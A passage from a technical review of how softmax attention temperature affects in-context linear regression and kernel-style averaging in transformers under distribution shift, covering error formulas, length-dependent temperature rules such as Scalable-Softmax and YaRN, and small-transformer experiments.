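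The term $ad/l$ corrects for short prompts. Even independent input variables correlate by chance within one prompt, so each variable's estimated coefficient includes some of the effect of the others. Each of these errors is small, but they add up over $d$ variables. Shrinking the prediction reduces the total error, and the best amount of shrinkage depends on $d/l$, the number of variables per example.

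The term $\sigma^2/(bl)$ plays the same role for label noise, but it is usually small. With 50 variables, 100 examples and $b$ = 1, noise of variance 1 raises the best temperature by only 0.01. Raising it by 0.5 would take noise of variance 50, equal to the variance of the noiseless labels when $a$ = 1.

Task variance $b$ appears only in the noise term. Without noise, larger coefficients change neither the best temperature nor the normalised error, as in linear attention. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect changing the temperature to help with the larger slopes and intercepts that Naim and colleagues tested.

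The paper's printed formula omits a factor of $v = 1/d$, which appears in its general formula and in an appendix. The printed version multiplies the right-hand side by $\operatorname{tr}(M^\top M)/\operatorname{tr}(M)$, which Demir and Doğan say is about 1. With their weights, however, $M$ is close to $d$ times the identity, so this ratio is about $d$. When $v$ is restored, the product of $v$ and this ratio is about 1, and the simplified formula is correct.

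The following example is not from the paper but applies its formulas. Take noiseless labels and a prompt with twice as many examples as variables, so $l = 2d$. The normalised error is

$$1-\frac{2a}{\tau}+\frac{1.5\,a^2}{\tau^2}$$

| Input variance at test time | τ = 1 | τ = 1.5 | τ = 3 | τ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0.50 | **0.33** | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 8.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 | **0.33** |

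When the variance is three times its training value, the layer has an error of 8.5 at τ = 1, far worse than always predicting zero. Setting τ to 3 reduces the error to 0.5, the same as at τ = 1 without the shift. Raising τ to 4.5 reduces it further to 1/3, but this last gain does not depend on the shift, because the unshifted layer improves by the same amount when τ goes from 1 to 1.5.

The extra gain exists because Demir and Doğan set the weights by hand, whereas training would already have included the factor of 1.5. In the trained solution of Zhang and colleagues, the corresponding factor is 1.525 for 20 variables and 40 examples. If a layer has a factor of 1.5 built in, its best temperature without shift is 1, which gives an error of 1/3. When the input variance triples, the layer's error is 3 at τ = 1 and returns to 1/3 at τ = 3. A temperature other than 1 therefore helps a trained layer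 of this kind only when there is a shift.

Least squares would make no error in either row of the table. At its best temperature, the layer's normalised error is $d/(l+d)$, which is still 0.09 with ten examples per variable.

### The simulations

Demir and Doğan simulated the same one-layer model, with approximate softmax and the weights described above, and found that its error closely followed the formulas. Without shift, its predictions approached those of the Bayes-optimal predictor as the prompt grew longer. Changing the input covariance raised the error, and the best temperature brought it back close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. Because an error of $d/(l+d)$ remains, such close agreement is possible at low noise only if the prompt contains many more examples than variables.

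The effect of task shift faded as the prompt grew. This matches the design of the layer, which pulls its estimate towards the average coefficients in training with a strength of $\sigma^2/l$. For example, if the noise variance is 1 and a coefficient averaged 5 in training but has a true value of 0 at test time, the estimate is about 0.45 with ten examples and about 0.05 with 100.

Demir and Doğan also varied the label noise in prompts with one example per variable. The more noise they added, the further the layer fell behind the Bayes-optimal predictor, and they report that the best temperature closed this gap. Their formula supports the claim when there is a lot of noise. The errors below exclude the noise in the query's own label and are fractions of the variance of the noiseless labels. When the noise variance equals that variance, the layer's error is 2 at τ = 1 and 0.67 at τ = 3, its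 best temperature, while a standard random-matrix calculation gives about 0.62 for the Bayes-optimal predictor. But without noise, the layer's lowest error is 0.5 and the Bayes-optimal error is close to zero. Raising the temperature helps with noise by shrinking the predictions, as ridge regression does, but shrinking them cannot replace the covariance information that the layer lacks.

In further simulations with 50 variables and a prompt length of 100, they changed the input variance, the task variance and the noise one at a time. The best temperature rose with the input variance and the noise, but hardly changed with the task variance. These simulations use the same approximate softmax as the derivation, so they test the algebra and the effect of the terms it drops, but not whether a layer with exact softmax behaves the same way.

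### One temperature for unequal variances

As in linear attention, one divisor cannot correct variables whose variances change by different factors. To see how much error remains, take two variables that both had variance 1 in training, and let their variances at test time be 1 and 4. With noiseless labels, a long prompt and coefficients of variance 1, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau}-1\right)^2+4\left(\frac{4}{\tau}-1\right)^2$$

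At temperature τ = 1 the error is 36, while always predicting zero gives an error of 5. The error is lowest at τ = 3.82, where it is 0.55, or 0.11 after normalisation.

Raising the temperature from τ = 1 to τ = 3.82 reduces the average error but makes the first variable's coefficient less accurate. That coefficient was correct at τ = 1 but falls to 26% of its true value at τ = 3.82, which accounts for nearly all the remaining error. If both true coefficients are 2, the correct answer for a query with inputs of 1 and 0 is 2. The layer gives 2 at τ = 1 and 0.52 at τ = 3.82.

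The best temperature favours the second variable because high-variance inputs contribute most to the average error. This makes sense if the aim is a low average error over the shifted distribution, but not under the stricter criterion of Naim and colleagues.

### Whether exact softmax behaves the same way

The approximation requires scores that are small compared with τ, but the weights Demir and Doğan chose produce very large ones. With $d$ = 50, $M$ is roughly 50 times the identity. For inputs of variance 1, the score between two different tokens has a standard deviation of 50 × √50, or about 350. The score of the query with itself is about 50 × 50 = 2,500.

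With exact softmax and scores of this size, the query itself would receive almost all the weight. Its label slot contains zero, so the layer would output zero. Excluding the query from its own attention would not help, because the output would then be a weighted average of the labels multiplied by $v$ = 1/50, which cannot exceed one fiftieth of the largest label in the prompt at any temperature. Approximate softmax avoids this limit because its weights are unbounded. For example, in a prompt of 100 tokens, a score 350 above the average gives a weight of about 3.5.

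Demir and Doğan acknowledge that the two versions diverge as τ approaches zero, but consider that limit irrelevant in practice. However, softmax depends only on the scores divided by τ, so a score of 350 at τ = 1 has the same effect as a score of 1 at τ = 1/350. With these weights, the approximation already fails at τ = 1.

This problem comes from the particular weights, and the correction for an evenly scaled shift does not depend on them. Suppose that scores depend only on products of two inputs, and that the output is a constant times a weighted average of the labels. If the variance of the inputs triples, every input grows by a factor of √3 and every score by a factor of 3. Dividing the scores by τ = 3 restores the original attention weights. Without noise, the labels, the prediction and the correct answer all grow by a factor of √3. For a single layer of this form, τ = $a$ therefore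 undoes the rescaling with exact softmax too, however large the scores are.

It remains to ask what scores a softmax layer has after real training. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained single layers of exact softmax attention on linear functions of five variables, with 40 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 0.1. The query did not attend to itself. From random starting weights, each head settled into a simple form, in which the score of example $i$ is $\omega\, x_i^\top x_q$ and the head's output is a weighted average of the labels multiplied by a number $\mu$. For a layer with one head, they approximate the expected error as

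$$1+\sigma^2-2\mu\omega+\mu^2\left(\omega^2+\frac{1+\sigma^2}{l}\,e^{d\omega^2}\right)$$

where $l$ is the number of examples and the noiseless labels have variance 1. The exponent $d\omega^2$ is the variance of the scores. If it is small, the exponential is close to $1+d\omega^2$ and the error is quadratic in $\omega$. Since changing the temperature replaces $\omega$ with $\omega/\tau$, the error then has the form $A/\tau^2-B/\tau+C$, as with approximate softmax.

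The exponential reflects the effective context size, which is the number of examples the head is in effect using. For Gaussian scores and a long prompt, this number is about $l\,e^{-d\omega^2}$, and the last term of the error is inversely proportional to it. When scores vary widely, the number falls sharply, and the error from noise and chance correlations grows far faster than the quadratic formula predicts.

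He and colleagues found that the accuracy of the approximation depends on the number of heads. A single head learned $\omega$ ≈ 0.52, which gives the scores a variance of about 1.35. The exponential of this variance is 3.9, while its linear approximation is 2.35. With two heads, the layer learned values of $\omega$ close to 0.13 and −0.13, with $\mu$ close to 3.5 and −3.5. The scores in each head have a variance of 0.08, so in a long prompt the effective context size is 92% of the full prompt. Layers with more heads learned nearly the same predictor as the two-head layer, and all of them had a lower error than the single head.

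Small scores are enough because the two heads have opposite signs. When attention is nearly flat, each head's output is mostly a multiple of the average label, plus a small part that depends on the query. Subtracting one head from the other cancels the average and adds the small parts together, and the large $\mu$ then scales the result to the right size. Demir and Doğan use a single head and suppress the average label by making $v$ small, which forces the scores to be large. A pair of opposite heads removes the average label while keeping the scores small enough for the approximation to hold.

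To first order, the pair of heads predicts

$$\hat y\approx\frac{1}{1+(1+\sigma^2)\,d/l}\;x_q^\top\left(\frac{1}{l}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\right)$$

Apart from the leading fraction, this is Demir and Doğan's rule for unshifted inputs. The fraction is one over the best temperature their formula gives for these data, where the coefficients of He and colleagues have variance $b = 1/d$. For five variables, 40 examples and noise of 0.1, the fraction is 0.88. So a softmax layer with two or more heads learns the correction for short prompts during training, and its temperature does not need to change until the data shift.

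The error formula of He and colleagues also gives an estimate of how a shift affects the trained two-head layer. If the variance of the inputs triples, the normalised error is roughly 4 at τ = 1 and 0.14 at τ = 3, compared with 0.20 without shift. The error at τ = 3 is lower than without shift because the noise stays the same while the labels get larger. He and colleagues did not run this test, but the calculation suggests that the result of Demir and Doğan also holds for a real softmax layer of this kind.

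The theory does not apply to layers with sharp attention. Changing the temperature only rescales a fixed prediction in approximate softmax, but in exact softmax with widely spread scores it also changes which examples the prediction relies on. The theory therefore cannot explain the failures that Naim and colleagues associate with a shrinking effective context, or predict whether flatter attention would fix them.

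### The moment-ratio rule

The best temperature depends on the covariance of the test inputs, the noise and the task distribution, which are all unknown for a language model. Demir and Doğan therefore looked for a rule that uses only the attention scores. If the means are zero and the coefficients have variance 1, their formula for a long prompt is

$$\tau^*=\frac{v\operatorname{tr}\left(\Lambda' M\Lambda' M^\top\Lambda'\right)}{\operatorname{tr}\left(\Lambda'\Lambda' M\right)}$$

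They compared this with two averages of the scores. The mean square of the score between two different tokens is $\operatorname{tr}(M\Lambda' M^\top\Lambda')$, and the mean score of a token with itself is $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda' M)$. These resemble the numerator and the denominator, except that each has one factor of $\Lambda'$ fewer. Hence the moment-ratio rule, by which the best temperature is roughly proportional to

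$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(z_i^\top M z_j)^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[z_i^\top M z_i\right]}, \qquad i\neq j$$

where $z_i$ is here the whole token $i$, not its score. When all input variances equal $a$, the missing factors cancel and the ratio is proportional to $a$, as it should be. For the two variables with variances 1 and 4, and a constant of proportionality that gives τ = 1 without shift, the rule yields 17/5 = 3.4 instead of 3.82. The error is then 0.62 instead of 0.55, so little is lost.

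The rule leaves out the correction for short prompts. With two examples per variable, this correction makes up a third of the best temperature, so in the earlier example the ratio alone would give 3 instead of 4.5. In their simulations, Demir and Doğan add the missing term, $(\sigma^2/b+ad)/l$, and the corrected rule closely matches the exact formula. But the added term again requires knowing the noise and the variances, which the rule was meant to avoid.

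Applying the rule to a language model raises further difficulties. The constant of proportionality is $v$ in the regression model, but the rule does not give its value for any other network. Adding the same amount to all the scores for a query also changes their mean and mean square, and therefore the recommended temperature, even though the softmax weights stay the same. If the mean score is close to zero, the ratio becomes extremely large. Demir and Doğan mention that they had to avoid numerical problems when they used the rule to choose a temperature for Llama 2.

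The paper's main text calls the rule a theoretically grounded approximation of the exact formula. But the appendix that derives the rule says that the derivation deliberately relaxes the rigour of the main results to obtain something of practical use, and that both the rule and the experiments based on it are preliminary.

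## When sharper attention is needed: steeper functions and longer prompts

Demir and Doğan's formula raises the temperature when inputs get larger or labels get noisier. But in exact softmax, where temperature also affects which examples count, the temperature should be below 1 for two common shifts: functions that vary faster than those in training, and longer prompts.

### Attention as a local average

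Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, analysed a single softmax head that predicts a weighted average of the context labels. Training adjusts how the head scores each example $x_i$ against the query $x_q$, and the best scores turn out to be $w\,x_i^\top x_q$, where $w$ is a single number. If every input has length 1, the dot product depends only on the distance between the two inputs, because $x_i^\top x_q = 1-\tfrac12\lVert x_i-x_q\rVert^2$. The constant cancels in softmax, which leaves

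$$a_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{w\,\lVert x_i-x_q\rVert^2}{2\tau}\right)$$

Examples close to the query therefore get the most weight, and the weight fades over a distance of about $\sqrt{\tau/w}$. Collins and colleagues call this neighbourhood the attention window. Dividing the temperature by four halves its width. Statisticians call the method kernel regression.

A wide window reduces noise by averaging many labels, but some of those labels come from places where the function has a different value. Narrowing the window avoids distant labels but leaves more noise in the average.

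As a small example, take the V-shaped function $f(x) = s\lvert x\rvert$, where $s$ is its steepness, and put the query at 0, so that the correct answer is 0. The prompt has five examples, at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose labels carry noise of variance 1. Let each score be minus half the squared distance to the query. The expected squared error has two parts:

$$\left(\sum_i a_i f(x_i)\right)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_i a_i^2$$

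The first part comes from averaging over the wrong places. The second is the noise variance divided by the effective context size.

| τ | Effective context size | Error, steepness 0.5 | Error, steepness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.56 | 0.65 | **0.82** |
| 1 | 3.48 | **0.41** | 2.28 |
| 4 | 4.81 | 0.49 | 4.65 |

Of these three temperatures, τ = 1 is best for the gentle function. For the steep function at τ = 1, the head predicts 1.41 on average, because it mixes in labels of 2 and 4 from the neighbouring examples. At τ = 0.25, the average prediction falls to 0.43. The error from noise rises from 0.29 to 0.64, but the total error falls by almost two thirds.

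### How training sets the width

Collins and colleagues prove that training makes this trade-off. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest amount by which a function changes per unit of distance. The width of the trained window depends on the quantity

$$\Lambda = \frac{nL^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of context examples and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. For functions made of two linear pieces that meet at a kink, with inputs of dimension $d$ on a sphere, the learned $w$ grows at least as fast as $\Lambda^{1/(d+2)}$ and at most as fast as $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$. Linear functions with an intercept give somewhat smaller exponents. The result requires a noise level that is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

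A rough calculation explains the form of the upper bound. If the window has width $h$, averaging over points other than the query adds a squared error of about $L^2h^2$. About $nh^d$ examples fall inside the window, so noise adds about $\sigma^2/(nh^d)$. These two errors are equal when $h^{d+2} = 1/\Lambda$. Since $w$ is proportional to $1/h^2$, it is then proportional to $\Lambda^{2/(d+2)}$.

The dependence is weak when there are many input variables. With five variables, making the functions ten times as steep multiplies $\Lambda$ by 100, the lower bound on $w$ by 1.9, and the upper bound by 3.7. If the best $w$ grows at a rate between the two, a head trained on the gentler functions would need a temperature between about 0.27 and 0.52 for the steeper ones. Multiplying the number of examples by 100 has the same effect, because the nearest examples are then closer to the query. Multiplying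 the standard deviation of the noise by ten has the opposite effect.

A trained head keeps the same window when the functions change. Collins and colleagues prove that on steeper test functions, its squared error grows at least with the square of the new steepness. Labels also scale with steepness, so this growth alone need not raise the normalised error, but a narrower window would give a lower error. On flatter functions, the error has a lower bound that depends on the training steepness, not the new one. The head still averages over too few examples, so it removes less noise than the flatter function would allow.

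Their experiments used single heads with five input variables. In training, $w$ grew with steepness and with the number of examples, and grew more slowly when the noise was larger. Heads trained on linear, kinked or cosine functions of equal steepness did about equally well on one another's tasks. But on cosine functions of steepness 1, heads trained on cosines ten times flatter or ten times steeper did much worse than a head trained on functions of steepness 1. (The text and the figure caption differ on whether the last head was trained on linear functions or cosines.) For this kind of head, matching the steepness matters more than matching the type of function.

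A function can also be steeper in some directions than in others. If the labels depend on only a few directions of the input, the best head ignores the rest. Collins and colleagues prove this for noiseless labels or prompts of two examples. Changing the temperature widens or narrows the window by the same factor in every direction, so it cannot make the head use a direction it has learned to ignore.

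The analysis fixes the multiplier on the labels at 1 and allows one head, so the model can only average locally. The two-head layers of He and colleagues instead fit a linear function across the whole prompt, so they do not need a new temperature for steeper lines. Whether a steeper function needs sharper attention thus depends on which method the model has learned. Inputs of unequal length also complicate this, because a dot product gives higher scores to long inputs as well as near ones.

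### Longer prompts dilute attention

Softmax weights add to 1, so every new token takes some weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that this eventually affects every head. If all $n$ scores lie within a range of δ, each weight satisfies

$$\frac1n\,e^{-\delta/\tau}\;\le\; a_j\;\le\;\frac1n\,e^{\delta/\tau}$$

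The upper bound is the largest possible numerator divided by $n$ times the smallest possible term. For fixed δ and τ, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so no token can keep a fixed share of the attention as $n$ grows.

A language model's attention scores stay bounded however long the prompt is, so the model can't avoid this problem by letting its scores keep growing with the prompt. The scores are bounded because the vocabulary is finite, the layers are continuous functions, and attention only averages vectors, which together keep the vectors within a bounded region.

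Suppose one item scores 5 above $n$ others that all have the same score. Its weight is $e^{5/\tau}/(e^{5/\tau}+n)$:

| Other items | Weight at τ = 1 | Temperature that keeps the weight at 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.35 |

A lead of 5 is realistic. When Veličković and colleagues gave Google's Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the range of scores in a head averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter model. A head with a range of 5.7 can give a single token at most 7% of its attention in a prompt of that length. However, the widest range in the larger model was 32.7, at which one token could keep half the attention against about 10¹⁴ others, so the proof has no practical consequence for such a head.

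Dilution harms tasks whose answer depends on a few items. For example, a model asked for the maximum should answer 9 when the prompt contains one 9 and many 3s, and 3 when it contains only 3s. As the number of 3s grows, the attention weight on the 9 eventually falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The head then produces the same output for both prompts, so a model that relies on it must get one of them wrong. Tasks that need an average over all the items do not have this problem.

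Regression falls in between. An attention head that averages over nearby examples needs a narrower window as examples become denser. In Demir and Doğan's formula, the best temperature also falls as the prompt grows, but it levels off once the correction for short prompts vanishes.

### A temperature that depends on entropy

As a partial remedy, Veličković and colleagues propose an adaptive temperature, which each head computes from its own attention weights. The measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, which is 0 when one token has all the weight and $\ln n$ when all $n$ weights are equal. The head first computes its weights at τ = 1. If their entropy is 0.5 or less, it keeps them. Otherwise it recomputes them at a temperature given by

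$$\frac1\tau = -1.791+4.917H-2.3H^2+0.481H^3-0.037H^4$$

with a cap that prevents τ from exceeding 1. An entropy of 1 gives τ = 0.79, and an entropy of 2 gives τ = 0.48.

Setting τ to zero, though simpler, would give all the weight to the top-scoring item even when that item is wrong. To find a compromise, they collected prompts in which the correct item did not have the top score. For each prompt they searched for the temperature that put the most weight on the correct item, then fitted the polynomial to the results.

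The first test used a small network with one attention head. Each item in a set had a random priority and one of ten classes, and the network had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. The temperature changed only at test time, so this experiment isolates its effect. The accuracies are averages over ten training runs:

| Items | τ = 1 | Adaptive temperature |
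|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but small. At 1,024 items, accuracy was 44.8 points lower than at 16 items, and the adaptive temperature recovered 3.9 of those points. One reason is that the priorities come from a fixed range, so the second-highest priority is closer to the maximum in a larger set. If the head ranks these two items in the wrong order, changing the temperature can't correct the order.

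With the formula's published coefficients, the temperature τ never falls much below 0.4, so the attention weights must still shrink towards zero in very long prompts, as the paper acknowledges. When the entropy reaches about 6, equivalent to attention spread evenly over 400 tokens, the formula's τ rises above 1 again and the cap turns off the correction.

As a harder test, Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Gemma model to carry out thirty standard algorithms, such as sorting, written out as text. Adding the adaptive temperature only at test time did not work well. A number in these prompts often spans several tokens, so an attention head reading it should not concentrate on just one. Using the adaptive temperature during fine-tuning as well gave better results than ordinary fine-tuning on nearly all the algorithms. Results were worse on a few, including heapsort and bubble sort,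 possibly because their prompts are longer than those used to fit the polynomial. The improvement supports training with an adaptive temperature, but it does not show that adding one to an already trained model helps.

### Length-dependent temperatures in language models

A simpler approach sets the temperature from the prompt length alone. In the example with one leading item, that item needs a lead of $\tau\ln n$ to get half the weight, so dividing the temperature by $\ln n$ keeps the required lead constant. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) tested such a rule in machine translation. The rule helped significantly when the model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones, but had no significant effect when training and test sentences had the same distribution of lengths.

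*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies each of the $n$ attention scores by $s\ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. This is equivalent to a temperature of $1/(s\ln n)$. In a long prompt, a token whose score leads all others by more than $1/s$ gets nearly all the weight. If all the scores lie within a range smaller than $1/s$, every weight approaches zero, so a head can still spread its attention when no token stands out.

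Nakanishi trained language models of 162 million parameters on sequences of 1,024 tokens. Adding the rule, with everything else unchanged, lowered the training loss by about 0.008. The rule helped much more in longer contexts. The model with the rule kept its loss low up to about ten times the training length, and at that length it could still find a seven-digit number hidden in the text. The standard model could find the number only in short contexts.

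Before the long-context tests, Nakanishi also multiplied a constant in the rotary position embeddings by 50. These embeddings encode a token's position by rotating its query and key vectors. The comparison is fair because every model got the same change. But the change made the standard model worse even at the lengths used in its training, and it harmed the model with the rule less. The reported advantage therefore combines resistance to dilution and to a change in the position encoding.

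Adding the rule to a finished model helped less, and it raised the loss in short contexts. In that test Nakanishi set $s$ to 0.168 at the start, so that $s\ln n$ averaged 1 over the training lengths. That value gives the following temperatures:

| Tokens in context | Temperature at $s$ = 0.168 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.52 |
| 384 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 |

Below about 380 tokens, attention becomes flatter than it was in training, which may explain the damage in short contexts. A model that switched to the rule for the last eighth of its training had nearly the same loss as one that used it throughout, but did not come close to it at finding the hidden number.

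YaRN, a method for extending the context of a finished language model, uses a temperature that depends on how far the context is extended. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, recommend

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 0.1\ln r + 1$$

for the LLaMA models, where $r$ is the new maximum length divided by the old one. An eightfold extension gives τ = 0.69 and a sixteenfold extension gives 0.61. They found the formula by searching for the temperature with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a given $r$, the best value was mostly the same across documents and across positions within a document.

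YaRN also compresses the position encoding so that distant positions resemble those seen in training. Peng and colleagues tested this compression with and without the temperature, which separates the two effects. These are perplexities for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, originally trained on 2,048 tokens:

| Extension | Text length | Compression only | With temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold, no fine-tuning | 2,048 | 4.98 | 4.37 |
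| 8-fold, no fine-tuning | 16,384 | 5.79 | 3.33 |
| 16-fold, fine-tuned | 2,048 | 4.14 | 4.19 |
| 16-fold, fine-tuned | 32,768 | 2.81 | 2.77 |

Without fine-tuning, changing the temperature makes a large difference. It improves perplexity even at 2,048 tokens, where the text does not exceed the training length, so sharper attention must be offsetting some of the harm from compressing the positions as well as any dilution in longer texts. After 400 steps of fine-tuning, the other weights have adapted and the benefit nearly disappears at 2,048 tokens, though at 8,192 tokens the temperature change still lowers perplexity from 3.62 to 3.30. Results on short tasks were mixed. Fine-tuned models with the temperature change scored 30.0 rather than 32.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but 35.1 rather than 33.4 on the truthfulness test TruthfulQA.

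It is also unclear how far dilution explains YaRN's success. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) attributes this success to sharper attention counteracting a rise in entropy, but finds that entropy rises steadily with length in only the first two layers of the model.

Nor do these rules agree on how fast the temperature should fall. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, compare them by writing $1/\tau$ as proportional to $(\ln n)^\xi$. Analyses that assume Gaussian scores give ξ = ½, Scalable-Softmax has ξ = 1, and YaRN has ξ = 2 because it scales both the query vectors and the keys. Their own theory derives the right scale from the scores themselves. For every distance $t$ below the top score, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens within that distance, including the top one. The critical value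 of $1/\tau$ is then

$$\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}$$

If $1/\tau$ is far below this value, softmax cannot separate the leading tokens, and if it is far above, one token gets nearly all the weight. For one token that scores 5 higher than 1,000 others, the value is ln(1,001)/5 = 1.38, or τ = 0.72, and that token gets half the weight. If the lead stays at 5 as the prompt grows, the rule has ξ = 1. A lead that changes with prompt length gives a different exponent.

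Hayase and Karakida tested the language model Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens. Qwen's default rule has ξ = 1, but perplexity was lowest for ξ between 2 and 2.5. They also let a small GPT model learn a separate temperature for every context length up to 1,024 tokens, and the best fit had ξ between 0.4 and 0.5. Nakanishi's similar experiment had suggested ξ = 1, though with a constant added to the logarithm. On this evidence, a rule tuned for one model or range of lengths may be wrong for another.

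### Opposite corrections

Larger inputs and noisier labels call for flatter attention, while steeper functions and longer prompts call for sharper attention, at least in a head that averages locally or has to pick out a few items. Real data can shift in several of these ways at once. In the V-shaped example, τ = 0.25 was the best of the three temperatures when the steepness was 2. If the noise variance also rises from 1 to 9, the errors at τ = 0.25, 1 and 4 become 5.96, 4.58 and 6.31, so τ = 1 is again the best, even though both the functions and the noise have changed.

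How the attention weights look is not a reliable guide either, because concentrated attention may be a fault or may be what a steep function requires. Flattening attention in the models of Naim and colleagues did not restore their accuracy on lines steeper than those in training. If those models average locally, the analysis by Collins and colleagues suggests that sharper attention would work better on such lines. But a head that only averages cannot extend a line beyond its examples at any temperature.

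## How small trained transformers fail under shift

A full transformer has many attention layers with other nonlinear components between them, so the theory of a single layer isn't enough to predict how it responds to shifted prompts. Experiments on small transformers trained from scratch give more direct evidence, but their results seem to conflict. One group's model tolerated most of the shifts tested, while another group's models failed soon after the data left the training range.

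### Shifts that a linear regression model tolerated

Garg and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in 2022. They trained their model on prompts with exact labels, drawing the inputs and coefficients from a standard Gaussian distribution, and then tested it on other kinds of prompts.

In one test, each input variable kept the same sign in all the context examples, but the query could have any signs, so it nearly always lay in a different region from the examples. With 40 examples, the model's error was 0.004, compared with 0.0006 on ordinary prompts. A method that averages the labels of the nearest examples does far worse on such prompts, so the model was not relying on nearby examples. In another test, the examples stayed the same while the query was rescaled. Doubling the query's size or shrinking it by a factor of up to 16 barely raised the error, and beyond those limits the error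 rose slowly.

With noisy labels, the model's error closely followed that of least squares, including its peak when the number of noisy examples is close to the number of variables, here 20. Ridge regression would have been better, but the model was trained only on exact labels, so training did not favor it.

Changes to the inputs of the whole prompt were harder. When a few directions had much more variance than the rest, the model matched least squares up to 10 examples and then stopped improving. Rescaling all the inputs, query included, did more damage than rescaling the coefficients. The errors that Garg and colleagues report do not allow for the scale of the labels, so the table also gives normalised errors, for prompts with 40 examples:

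| Scaling factor | Inputs scaled, reported error | Inputs scaled, normalised error | Coefficients scaled, reported error | Coefficients scaled, normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.30 | 2.7 | 0.0012 | 0.011 |
| 1/2 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.0278 | 0.003 |

Relative to the size of the labels, the model does much worse when the inputs are shrunk to a third than when they are tripled, even though tripling gives the largest reported errors. On the shrunken inputs, it would have done better by always answering zero.

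In these results, the full transformer also behaves differently from a single layer of linear attention. For long prompts, the layer's formula predicts normalised errors of 64 when the inputs triple and 0.79 when they shrink to a third. The transformer avoids nearly all of this error on large inputs but does worse than the layer on small ones. It is sensitive to the same shift, but a single wrong multiplier does not describe its errors.

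### The sudden rise in error for larger coefficients

Naim and colleagues trained models of the same size, with 12 layers and 8 heads, on simpler functions. They trained a separate model for each polynomial degree from 1 to 6, drawing inputs and coefficients uniformly from −1 to 1. At test time they kept the inputs in that range and drew the coefficients from a wider one.

All six models achieved in-distribution in-context learning, but none achieved distribution-independent in-context learning, which requires the same accuracy for every polynomial and every query once the prompt contains enough examples ($n+1$ for degree $n$).

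For straight lines, the mean squared errors were as follows. The kernel methods received the same context examples as the transformer.

| Method | Coefficients within ±1 | ±2 | ±3 | ±5 | ±10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Transformer, normalised error | 0.00002 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Weighted average of nearby labels (Nadaraya–Watson) | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
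| Kernel ridge regression, Gaussian kernel | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| Kernel ridge regression, polynomial kernel | 0.00002 | 0.00009 | 0.0002 | 0.0007 | 0.002 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The transformer's normalised error grows about a thousandfold when the coefficient range widens from ±1 to ±2, and another sevenfold from ±2 to ±3. It then rises more slowly towards 1, the error from always answering zero. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse. The label fits when the error is compared with the near-perfect accuracy on the original range, but an application that tolerates a normalised error of 2% would still work at ±2.

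The kernel methods also make larger errors on steeper lines, but only because the labels are larger. Their predictions are proportional to the labels, so their squared error grows with the square of the coefficient range and their normalised error stays roughly constant. At coefficient ranges of ±3 and wider, even the weighted average of nearby labels is more accurate than the transformer. The rule the transformer has learned is neither least squares nor one of these kernel methods.

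The other polynomials gave similar results. With coefficients drawn from a distribution ten times as wide as in training, the normalised error was between 0.53 and 0.68 for all six degrees.

This looks inconsistent with the earlier experiment, where tripling the coefficients left a normalised error of only 0.003. One likely reason is that the earlier experiment's training labels spread widely, because it used 20 variables and Gaussian coefficients, which have no upper limit. Even after those coefficients triple, about two thirds of the labels lie within three standard deviations of the training average. In the straight-line experiment, no training label exceeds 2, while coefficients of up to 3 produce labels of up to 6. Neither group tested this explanation.

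### Failures without larger numbers

The models also fail on unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size, so large labels can't be the only problem. Naim and colleagues trained a model on lines with inputs from 0 to 1 and tested it on inputs from −1 to 0. The new inputs were no larger in magnitude, but the model's accuracy dropped sharply once they fell below 0.

They also tried a harder problem with ten input variables. Each target function was a random neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units, and a prompt contained up to 100 examples. The model's normalised error was already 0.23 on data like its training data. Multiplying the labels by ten raised the error from 0.23 to 0.79. Widening the inputs from ±1 to ±3 raised the error from 0.23 to 0.77, and it stayed close to 1 for wider inputs.

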